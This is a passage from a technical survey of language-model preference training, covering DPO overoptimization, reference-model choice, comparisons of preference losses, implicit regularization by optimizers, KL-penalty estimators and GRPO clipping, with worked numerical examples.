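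In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality as in reinforcement learning, even though DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses and seven values of β. The SLiC loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ), is zero once the gap Δ reaches 1/β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

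With small coefficients, quality peaked after about a quarter of an epoch and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. With 92,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was rising for the first 150. A developer who trained for the usual full epoch would have gone well past the best checkpoint.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support that particular formula. IPO produced lower divergences than DPO at the same β, and its win rates showed little or no decline in the largest model. Win rates with SLiC declined much as they did with DPO, even though SLiC's loss stops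 falling once the gap is large enough, so the lack of a finite minimum is probably not the only cause of the decline.

A second cause, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a dataset contains two responses, each preferred to the other once, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each 50% achieves this, and so does one that gives each 0.1% and the other 99.8% to a response that nobody has rated. In the summarization runs, the loss had little relation to the quality of the summaries, so a developer could not have found the best checkpoint by watching the loss.

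These results also show that falling probabilities are not always a bad sign. As the preferred responses became less likely, quality improved before it declined. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so almost any change from that model lowers the average probability of those responses.

### When DPO matches reinforcement learning

In May 2026 Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argued that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same objective only if the reference model is good enough. Their condition for every pair is

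log(π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β

With a true reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is −10. If the reference favors the rejected response by 12 nats, the condition fails, and the policy that maximizes the penalized reward still favors that response by 2 nats, making it seven times as likely as the preferred one. A DPO run that reached this policy would have lowered its loss from 0.69 to 0.31 without reversing the ranking. Yang and colleagues add that DPO's gradient weakens as the loss falls, so a run can get stuck with the wrong ranking. They propose adding a constraint that favors policies which rank the preferred response first.

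The example shows a real failure of both methods. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the first response, and for labels in that proportion DPO's loss is lowest at Δ = 10, which is also the optimum for reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove more generally that the two methods share an optimum whenever the reward-model loss has a minimizer, with no condition on the reference. Yang and colleagues' inequality is therefore better understood as the condition for the shared optimum to agree with people's preferences. The two methods differ when the labels are perfectly consistent, because the reward-model loss then has no minimizer.

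### Choosing DPO's reference model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommended using the supervised model as the reference if it had generated the response pairs. If that model wasn't available, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used that. In either case training starts from the reference model, so every pair begins with the same loss and the same weight. With a different reference, some pairs would start with a large Δ and contribute little to the gradient.

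*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, summarizes experiments that varied the reference for Mistral 7B. Lowering β to its best value raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 12.36 to 16.25, and reducing β further lowered the score. Switching to a stronger reference that had already been through preference training raised the score to 20.25. Using Llama 3, from a different model family, as the reference gave worse results. In these experiments, the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of β.

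Some methods drop the reference because DPO trains on a gap relative to it, while a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone (*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, 2026). SimPO, one such method, compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and requires a fixed margin between them. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses. They found that SimPO and ORPO, another loss without a reference, did at least as well as DPO on one test with an 8-billion-weight model, but that DPO and IPO did better when the model had seen only 1% to 5% of the supervised data beforehand.

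### Does the choice of loss matter?

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, often reporting that the new loss beats it. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses equally, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, 3-billion-weight models trained with the tuned losses beat the reference summaries 87.2% to 92.6% of the time, a range of 5.4 points. By comparison, tuning β alone raised the win rate of the weakest loss, ASFT, by 43.4 points.

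Differences between losses were clearer with the 8-billion-weight model. The four losses that compare the two responses with each other, including DPO and IPO, reached 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts. The four that push each response's score up or down separately reached 13.5% to 17.3%. The team suspects that the second group wastes capacity by continuing to adjust pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The losses do differ, but less than results with untuned settings would suggest.

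*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. But scores varied by about 2.3 points between seeds and the test corrected for many comparisons, so the study would probably have missed an improvement of less than about six points.

SimPO was the only variant with a significant difference, at 38.2%, yet it had the highest ArenaHard score in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison of models with 8 billion weights. The models or tasks could explain the contrast, but the settings probably contributed. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes another preference loss, reports that its model did not learn at all with SimPO's usual learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the researchers had to double it.

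On some tasks, the settings hardly matter either. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applied DPO to a model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, and found that changing the learning rate or β made only a modest difference. DPO had little left to change because the model had already been through nine epochs of supervised training on the task and only had to choose between a right and a wrong label.

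### Settings in recent recipes

The name DPO refers to more than one loss. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a length-normalized version, which divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, used the same version and describes DPO as inherently length-normalized, although the original formula sums the per-token log-ratios without dividing by length.

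The ordinary and length-normalized versions need very different coefficients. For two responses of 500 tokens each, a normalized β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.01, and a loss of 0.1 requires a total gap of 225 nats. For two responses of 50 tokens each, the same normalized β is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1. A reader who mistook the 5 for an ordinary coefficient would think the penalty in the 500-token example was 500 times stronger than it is.

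The table also includes *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which tuned DPO separately for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A dash means the value is not known.

| Work | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, 7B reasoning model | 5, normalized | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Ettinger and colleagues, 32B reasoning model | 5, normalized | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
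| Ettinger and colleagues, 7B instruction model | 5, normalized | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| *When Data is the Algorithm*, 7B and 8B models | 5, normalized | – | 1 |
| *GAW-PO* | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | 0.01 to 0.3 tried | 1 × 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – |

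The learning rates differ by a factor of about 70. Even within Olmo 3, the 7-billion-weight instruction and reasoning models were trained with the same β, but the instruction model's learning rate was 12.5 times the reasoning model's. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) therefore varies the learning rate and β together, in grids of one-epoch runs with the other settings fixed. Its main grids use a single seed, so small differences between neighboring runs may be due to chance.

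Training usually lasts one epoch, so the number of preference pairs determines when it stops. Ettinger and colleagues found that performance improved with more training up to a point that depended on the task, then declined. They kept to one epoch and searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs, settling on 150,000 pairs for the smaller reasoning model, 200,000 for the larger one and 260,000 for the instruction model.

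## Implicit regularization: what the optimizer prefers among equal losses

In the two-weight example, three runs reached zero loss at three different points, and the optimizer and the starting weights determined which point each run reached. Implicit regularization is a preference among solutions with equal loss that comes from the optimizer and not from any term in the loss. Some of its sources are simple enough to work out by hand.

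### The step size acts as a penalty

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow a smooth path downhill, known as gradient flow. Real steps go straight ahead for a distance that depends on η, so they leave this path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the steps stay closer to the smooth path of a slightly different loss:

modified loss = loss + (η/4) × (squared length of the gradient)

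*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same formula for full-batch training. A single weight w with the loss ½ · s · w² shows where the formula comes from. One gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηs, which is 0.8 if ηs = 0.2. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies w by e^(−0.2), or 0.819. The extra term changes the exponent to −0.22, so the flow multiplies w by 0.803, much closer to the real step's 0.8.

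The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the penalty vanishes there, and the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. It can still affect which minimum a run reaches, because it changes the path. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. For the input 1 and the correct answer 1, the loss is

½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights alone determine where it ends. A gradient descent step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², and the modified loss predicts the same shrinkage to leading order. Larger steps therefore bring the two weights closer together in size. The table shows runs that start from (3, 1). Its last column gives the largest curvature of the loss at the end point, which is a² + b² for this model.

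| Learning rate | Final weights | Final loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (2.85, 0.35) | 0 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | (2.79, 0.36) | 0 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | (2.49, 0.40) | 0 | 6.4 |

Barrett and Dherin looked for the same effect in five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fit the training images perfectly, those with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. The learning rate could have raised accuracy in some other way, so they also added the penalty explicitly to the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%. This supports the view that the penalty itself is useful, although they say it is probably just one part of what regularizes large networks.

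### Some minima are too steep to settle in

The learning rate also limits how sharply curved a minimum can be for gradient descent to settle there. Close to a minimum with curvature S, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and land farther away each time. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the limit on S is 20 at η = 0.1 and 40 at η = 0.05.

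| Minimum | Curvature | Distance multiplied by, η = 0.1 | Distance multiplied by, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.25) | 16.1 | −0.61 | 0.20 |
| (5, 0.2) | 25.04 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

At η = 0.1, training can settle at (4, 0.25) but not at (5, 0.2), except by landing exactly on it. At η = 0.05, it can settle at either.

At the larger learning rate, a run that starts at (5, 0.21), right beside the second minimum, moves away from it. The loss climbs from 0.001 to 8.4 over twelve steps as the jumps grow. Every jump shrinks a² − b², whichever side of the curve it lands on, because the shrinkage depends on the square of ab − 1. After a few more steps the curvature is low enough for the jumps to get smaller, and the run settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is 12.8. With η = 0.05, a run from the same start settles at (5, 0.2).

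### Training at the edge of stability

In practice, full-batch training of neural networks usually runs into this limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, define sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In one of their runs, a small image transformer trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. This rise is common in neural networks, and nobody has explained it.

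Once the sharpness passed the limit of 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss rose. The sharpness then fell back below the limit and the oscillations shrank. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, with the sharpness hovering around the limit while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

The sharpness falls because of a gradient term that the usual analysis leaves out. When the weights are displaced by x from the center of the oscillation, this term is ½ · x² · ∇S, where ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. The main effect of the displacement changes sign with x and cancels over time. The extra term depends on x², so it never cancels, and each step moves the weights slightly toward lower sharpness.

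Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillations to get a smooth path that they call the central flow. When one direction is at the limit, it is

rate of change of w = −η × [∇L + ½ · σ² · ∇S]

Here L is the loss and σ² is the variance of the oscillations. Because the sharpness is observed to stay at the limit, σ² must take the one value that keeps it there. The flow then follows the gradient with the part that would raise the sharpness removed. The effective objective of such a run is the stated loss subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η, so halving the learning rate doubles the maximum sharpness allowed.

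In the transformer run, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss did slightly better than gradient flow before training reached the edge of stability, but failed afterwards. They had expected their formula to cover most learning rates used in practice. These results suggest that for full-batch training, the formula mainly describes the early part of a run, and the 2/η limit matters more after that.

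The same team also studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In a simplified version with one step size for all the weights, the optimizer's actual step size settles at 2/S, where S is the sharpness, whatever learning rate the developer chooses. The learning rate then determines only how strongly the oscillations push toward lower sharpness, so it acts as the weight on a sharpness penalty that isn't in the stated loss.

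Cohen and colleagues derived these flows by informal reasoning and checked them numerically on several kinds of network. Every run used the full dataset for each step. Others have seen similar oscillations when training on small batches, but extending the central flow to that case is an open problem.

### Momentum and Adam change the effective loss

Most optimizers also use past gradients. Heavy-ball momentum replaces the current gradient with a sum in which the gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ. (The papers write β for μ, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) If the gradients barely change, each step is 1/(1 − μ) times as long, or ten times for the common value μ = 0.9.

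Momentum does more than lengthen the steps, because the old gradients come from places the run has already left. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, express each past position in terms of the current one and collect what is left over. To a good approximation, gradient descent with momentum does the same as plain gradient descent with the longer step on the loss

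loss + ημ / (2(1 − μ)²) × (squared length of the gradient)

For μ = 0.9, momentum contributes 45η to the penalty coefficient. The longer effective step, 10η, adds a quarter of the step size, or 2.5η, for a total of 47.5η. This matches the formula (1 + μ)η / (4(1 − μ)²) in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023). Plain gradient descent with steps of the same length has a penalty 19 times smaller. Two developers could therefore report the same loss and effective step size but have trained with very different implicit penalties, if only one used momentum.

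In a second paper, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, prove that for small enough steps on a fixed loss, momentum quickly settles into behavior that matches plain gradient descent on a modified loss exactly. That loss has no closed formula, but they show how to approximate it to any order. With small batches, a further term appears when they average over the order of the examples:

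ημ / (2(1 − μ)(1 + μ)) × (variance of the gradient between examples) / (batch size)

This term penalizes weights at which the gradients of individual training examples point in different directions. Doubling the batch size halves the term, so the batch size also affects the solution.

For AdamW, the first of the two papers finds a term with the opposite sign. Adam's two running averages have memory settings β₁ and β₂, and the memory adds

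η × (β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)) × (sum of the absolute slopes)

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990, and with β₂ = 0.95 it is −10. A negative coefficient favors steep slopes, so Cattaneo and Shigida say that memory anti-regularizes AdamW. The term is nearly absent for Lion, a sign-based optimizer, and they suggest this partly explains reports that Lion generalizes better. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) had similarly found that Adam can either penalize the sum of absolute slopes or hinder its reduction, depending on the settings and the stage of training, and that it typically hinders the reduction.

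This seems to conflict with the finding that RMSProp moves toward lower sharpness, but the two analyses make different assumptions. Cattaneo and Shigida's approximation requires steps small enough for past gradients to resemble the current one, while Cohen and colleagues study the regime in which the gradient swings back and forth from step to step. The analyses also concern different quantities, the steepness of the slope in the first and the curvature in the second. Neither result alone is enough to conclude that Adam finds flatter or sharper solutions than gradient descent in a large model.

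### When the loss has no minimum, the optimizer chooses the direction

If a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, its loss keeps falling as the weights grow, as the DPO loss also does. The weights never converge, but their direction can, and that direction determines how the model classifies new inputs.

A classifier with two weights computes the score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label "yes", so the loss is −log σ(w₁ + 2w₂). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), while a sign-based optimizer moves them along (1, 1). The loss approaches zero in both cases. But for the new input (3, −2), the score is negative after gradient descent and positive after sign-based training, so the two models make opposite predictions.

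Each direction has the largest margin by its own measure of size, where the margin is the score of the worst-classified training example divided by the size of the weights. If size means ordinary length, (1, 2) has a margin of 2.24 and (1, 1) has 2.12. If it means the largest single weight, the margins are 2.5 and 3. Gunasekar and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear classifiers with the closely related exponential loss, an optimizer that takes the steepest step by some measure of size ends in the direction with the largest margin by that measure. Pascanu and colleagues point out that many popular optimizers amount to steepest descent under different measures, which is one reason to expect different solutions from them.

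Adam again starts out like the sign-based optimizer, because it rescales the gradients. But it adds a tiny constant, ε, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the rescaling fails, and Adam's steps slowly turn toward (1, 2). Its final direction therefore depends on ε, which few people think of as a choice about the model, though real runs would normally stop long before the turn.

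Cattaneo and Shigida cite proofs that weight decay makes AdamW and Lion minimize the loss under a limit on the largest weight. With sign-based steps, each step pushes a weight w by η while decay pulls it back by η·λ·w. The two balance when the weight reaches 1/λ, so the limit is therefore 10 for λ = 0.1.

### Evidence from trained networks

These calculations show that optimizers must differ in small models. To find out whether they differ in useful ways in neural networks, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on one task after another. Their first experiment compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW and Shampoo on three tasks, each using handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different way. Unlike Adam-type methods, Shampoo accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope of the loss with respect to other weights.

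The researchers tuned each optimizer separately, started all three from the same weights and stopped training on each task at the lowest test error. Over ten seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy on the three tasks after training on all of them. The researchers attribute this advantage to less forgetting, because every network had learned each task about as well as it could when it was trained on that task. The Shampoo networks also used fewer independent directions to represent the images, which may leave more room for later tasks.

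The second experiment trained networks on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then on 2 and 3, and so on. At the end, a network trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap, so the difference was probably not just due to Adam taking larger steps. Pascanu and colleagues present both experiments as illustrations, and the networks had only one or two hidden layers. The experiments matched the optimizers on tuning and stopping rule but not on training loss, so they are more direct evidence of a difference between whole training recipes than of a preference among solutions with equal loss. Pascanu and colleagues also concede that a developer could often get the same effect by writing the model's weights in a different form instead of changing the optimizer.

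Comparing models at truly equal loss requires data whose lowest possible loss is known. Liu and colleagues used artificial text of this kind in 2022 and found that models with nearly the same pre-training loss performed differently on later tasks. Their models ranged from 2 million to 730 million weights. At the same loss, larger models transferred better, and so did models at flatter minima. They measured flatness by the sum of the curvatures in all directions, with a lower sum meaning a flatter minimum.

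They also proved that SGD drifts toward flatter minima in language modeling. Gradients still differ between batches even at the lowest loss, because text is never fully predictable, and this noise keeps the weights moving. But the proof is about SGD, while the experiments used AdamW. The results are consistent with the explanation that the optimizer finds flat solutions and that flat solutions transfer well, but they don't test that explanation as a whole.

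Batch noise also complicates Yu and Morozov's comparison of SGD with a quasi-Newton method. The SGD runs used batches of 64 images and the quasi-Newton runs used the whole dataset, so the differences between the solutions could come from the noise as well as from the use of curvature.

Comparisons with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, have a similar problem. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to draw a picture by computing each pixel's color from its position. They then changed the weights one at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The network's compositional score was the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Muon produced higher scores than Adam, but it also reached a lower training loss, and the gap in scores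 matched the gap in loss, so Muon may just have optimized better.

Another comparison in the same paper is more relevant to equal losses. The target pictures come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking their favorites while a program mutated the networks that drew them. The bred networks have tidy internal parts that several features of the picture share. Earlier work had trained networks by gradient descent to copy these pictures closely, and those networks were tangled inside. The two methods can thus produce networks that generate nearly the same picture in very different ways. Breeding also changed the networks' wiring, so the search method is only part of the difference. When Do and colleagues kept the bred wiring and retrained the other weights with Adam, the result was partly tidy, but never as tidy as the original.

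### Reinforcement learning without a penalty still stays close

Without a KL penalty, all ways of splitting the probability among correct answers have the same loss. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, among these, training favors policies close to the starting model.

They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated older ones. With reinforcement learning, performance on the older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning it fell, most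 steeply for maths.

To look for the cause of the forgetting, the team trained a small three-layer network to convergence on a simplified version of the problem. The network first learned digits and pictures of clothing, and was then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. These KL results take the starting model as the first distribution, while the usual penalty takes it as the second. In the small network, the usual order predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

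Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the smaller divergence. It trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these effects by testing four methods on the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which lowers the probability of wrong answers but trains on fixed data, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The smaller divergence therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

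They also prove that an idealized form of training with 0/1 rewards ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the earlier example, the starting model gave two correct solutions, A and B, probabilities of 9% and 1%. The closest always-correct policy keeps this 9:1 ratio, as the KL-penalized optimum does, and its divergence from the starting model is 2.30 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only solution B would raise the probability of B to 100%, with a divergence of 4.61 nats.

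The proof treats each round of training as a complete reweighting of the model's own samples, and this idealization matters. Plain gradient steps on one adjustable score per answer would keep increasing A's share, because the model samples A more often, until it approached 100%. The divergence would then be 2.41 nats, still close to the minimum, but the policy would have lost solution B. So a model can stay close to its starting point by this measure and still lose variety, as happened in earlier experiments on maths problems.

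Chen and colleagues independently found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and also traced it to training on the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when they generated new training answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. Answers from the initial model alone were not enough. Their simulations suggest the result depends on the starting model. When the policy was a single bell curve, the objective corresponding to reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised one (0.70 versus 0.64 on their measure). It caused less forgetting only when the policy had separate peaks for old and new behavior, which they consider more realistic.

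These comparisons do not isolate the optimizer, because the two methods also train on different data. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network supervised labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The source of the data therefore also affects which solution training favors, and knowing that a model was trained by "reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward" tells us more about the likely result than knowing the formula alone. Neither team tested the largest models, and a model trained for thousands of steps can still move far from where it began.

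### Random search and the meaning of flatness

Much of the interest in implicit regularization comes from wanting to explain why large networks generalize, given that many settings of their weights would fit the training data but fail on new data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that small networks located by random search, without gradients, generalize about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This challenges the view that generalization depends on the optimizer's bias. If most of the weights that fit the data generalize well, an optimizer can find good ones without being biased toward them.

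This is a serious objection to the claim that networks generalize because of gradient descent, but it is limited to training sets small enough for random search to fit. If random weights answered yes-or-no questions like coin flips, fitting 20 training labels would take about a million tries, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. The objection also concerns only average accuracy on ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that had similar accuracy on such data but different accuracy on pixelated images. Networks found by random search and gradient descent could likewise have similar average accuracy but differ in how much they forget, how they respond to unusual inputs or how they behave after fine-tuning.

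Cattaneo and Shigida describe the evidence as mixed on whether flat minima generalize better, and Pascanu and colleagues note a dispute over whether flatness is well defined. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has a minimum at (1, 1) with a curvature of 2 and another at (5, 0.2) with a curvature of 25.04. Both models multiply their input by exactly 1, so they are equally accurate despite their different curvatures. A correlation between flatness and performance, such as the one Liu and colleagues found, may therefore reflect some other property that varies with flatness in those runs.

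Two such models that make identical predictions can still differ once training resumes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes them toward a new correct answer of 2, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. After one step, the model that started at (1, 1) multiplies its input by 1.21, while the model that started at (4, 0.25) multiplies its input by 2.62, overshooting the target.

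## When the update rule does not follow the written objective

In the two-weight example, a program that shrank both weights by 2% per step settled where the written loss was 0.69 instead of zero. Reinforcement learning code for language models can similarly move the weights in a different direction from the one the published formula implies. This mismatch is easy to miss because the code often contains the formula and departs from it in how it differentiates it, reweights it or applies it to text.

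### Two ways to estimate the KL penalty

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from responses that the policy samples. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Two estimators are common:

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both equal the true divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, because ρ averages 1. Suppose a prompt has two one-token answers, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives it 0.9. K1 is −0.59 when the policy samples A and 1.61 when it samples B, while K3 is 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B. Both average 0.51 nats. Many developers prefer K3 because its values are closer together, which makes an average over a few samples less noisy.

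A good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad estimate of its gradient. When the weights change, the estimator's average changes for two reasons: its value for each answer changes, and the policy samples the answers at different rates. Adding the estimator to the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in values, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the change in sampling rates.

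For each choice, the table shows the average gradient with respect to the policy's log-odds of A. A negative number means that training raises the probability of A, moving it toward the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Reference gives A 0.9 | Reference gives A 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| K1 in the reward | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.40 | −0.49 |
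| K3 in the reward | −0.15 | −0.66 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives A a probability p and the reference gives it q, the true KL gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between their log-odds. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, that is 0.25 × (0 − 2.20) = −0.55. Putting K3 in the loss instead gives a gradient of p − q, which is −0.4. When q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the true gradient roughly doubles in size, but the K3 gradient grows by less than a quarter.

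K1 in the loss has no effect on average. Its gradient is 0.5 when the policy samples A and −0.5 when it samples B, and these cancel. The reference model doesn't affect the gradient, because its probabilities don't depend on the weights being trained. A developer could publish a KL penalty with β = 1 and include it in the code, and it would only add noise to the gradient.

### What K3 in the loss optimizes instead

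The difference p − q is the exact gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. So for a one-token answer, a run with K3 in the loss effectively maximizes the reward minus β times the swapped divergence. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum satisfies p(1 − p) = β(p − q), where p and q are now the probabilities of a right answer. The table compares this optimum with the published objective's for the same two prompts as before.

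| β | Reference 0.1: published / K3 in loss | Reference 0.001: published / K3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.003 / 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.90 |

At β = 0.2, a model trained on the published objective would usually be wrong on the harder prompt, while one trained with the code would be right 80% of the time. On the easier prompt, the code restrains the model more than the published objective does, so no single change to β would correct both errors.

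Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues show in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that, for longer responses, K3 in the loss follows the swapped divergence one token at a time, over text the policy itself has written. They warn that such updates may not be the gradient of any function, in which case nothing guarantees that a run stays near an optimum once it reaches one.

Using K3 as the KL penalty in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. K1 is −1.61 for B, so subtracting it raises B's reward, and the policy moves back toward B. K3 is never negative, so subtracting it can't raise B's reward. It is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, which lowers B's reward more than A's and makes B even rarer. The resulting gradient is −0.20, while the true KL gradient is 0.20.

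### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 7,500 maths problems and coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They used the model at the start of training as the reference and drew each batch from the current policy.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. K1 in the loss should have behaved like training with no penalty, but the Llama runs were unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. With Qwen, training was unstable at a coefficient of 1 and stable at 0.05, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of the runs in between. The instability probably arose because a gradient term that averages zero still adds noise to each step.

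Training was stable with both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its models scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on two maths tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain was larger on maths (16%) than on the science questions (4%).

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. In a further experiment at β = 0.1, they put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient. With this setup, both K1 and K3 did better than K3 in the loss alone, as their explanation predicts. But the same coefficient can give penalties of different strengths, as the tables above show, and smaller coefficients gave better results with either stable method. In a separate test on predicting the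 output of code, training with no penalty did best. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a weaker pull toward the reference. Comparing runs that ended at the same divergence would help separate the two explanations.

The choice also matters when some machines generate responses with a slightly old copy of the model while others update the weights, as often happens in large projects. None of the four combinations then gives the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model this way with β = 0.005, and again only two combinations were stable, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. Runs with no penalty were also unstable, so even a biased penalty was useful here.

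GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss, while early work on learning from human feedback put K1 in the reward. The same description of a KL penalty, with the same β, can therefore refer to either method.

### Clipping in GRPO

Developers often take several training steps on one batch of sampled responses. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO deals with this by tracking, for each token, the ratio w of its new probability to its old one, and it maximizes

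min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage, which is positive for responses that scored above their group's average and negative for those below it. The clip function limits w to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The expression becomes constant, so its gradient is zero, once w rises above 1 + ε for a token in an above-average response or falls below 1 − ε for a token in a below-average one.

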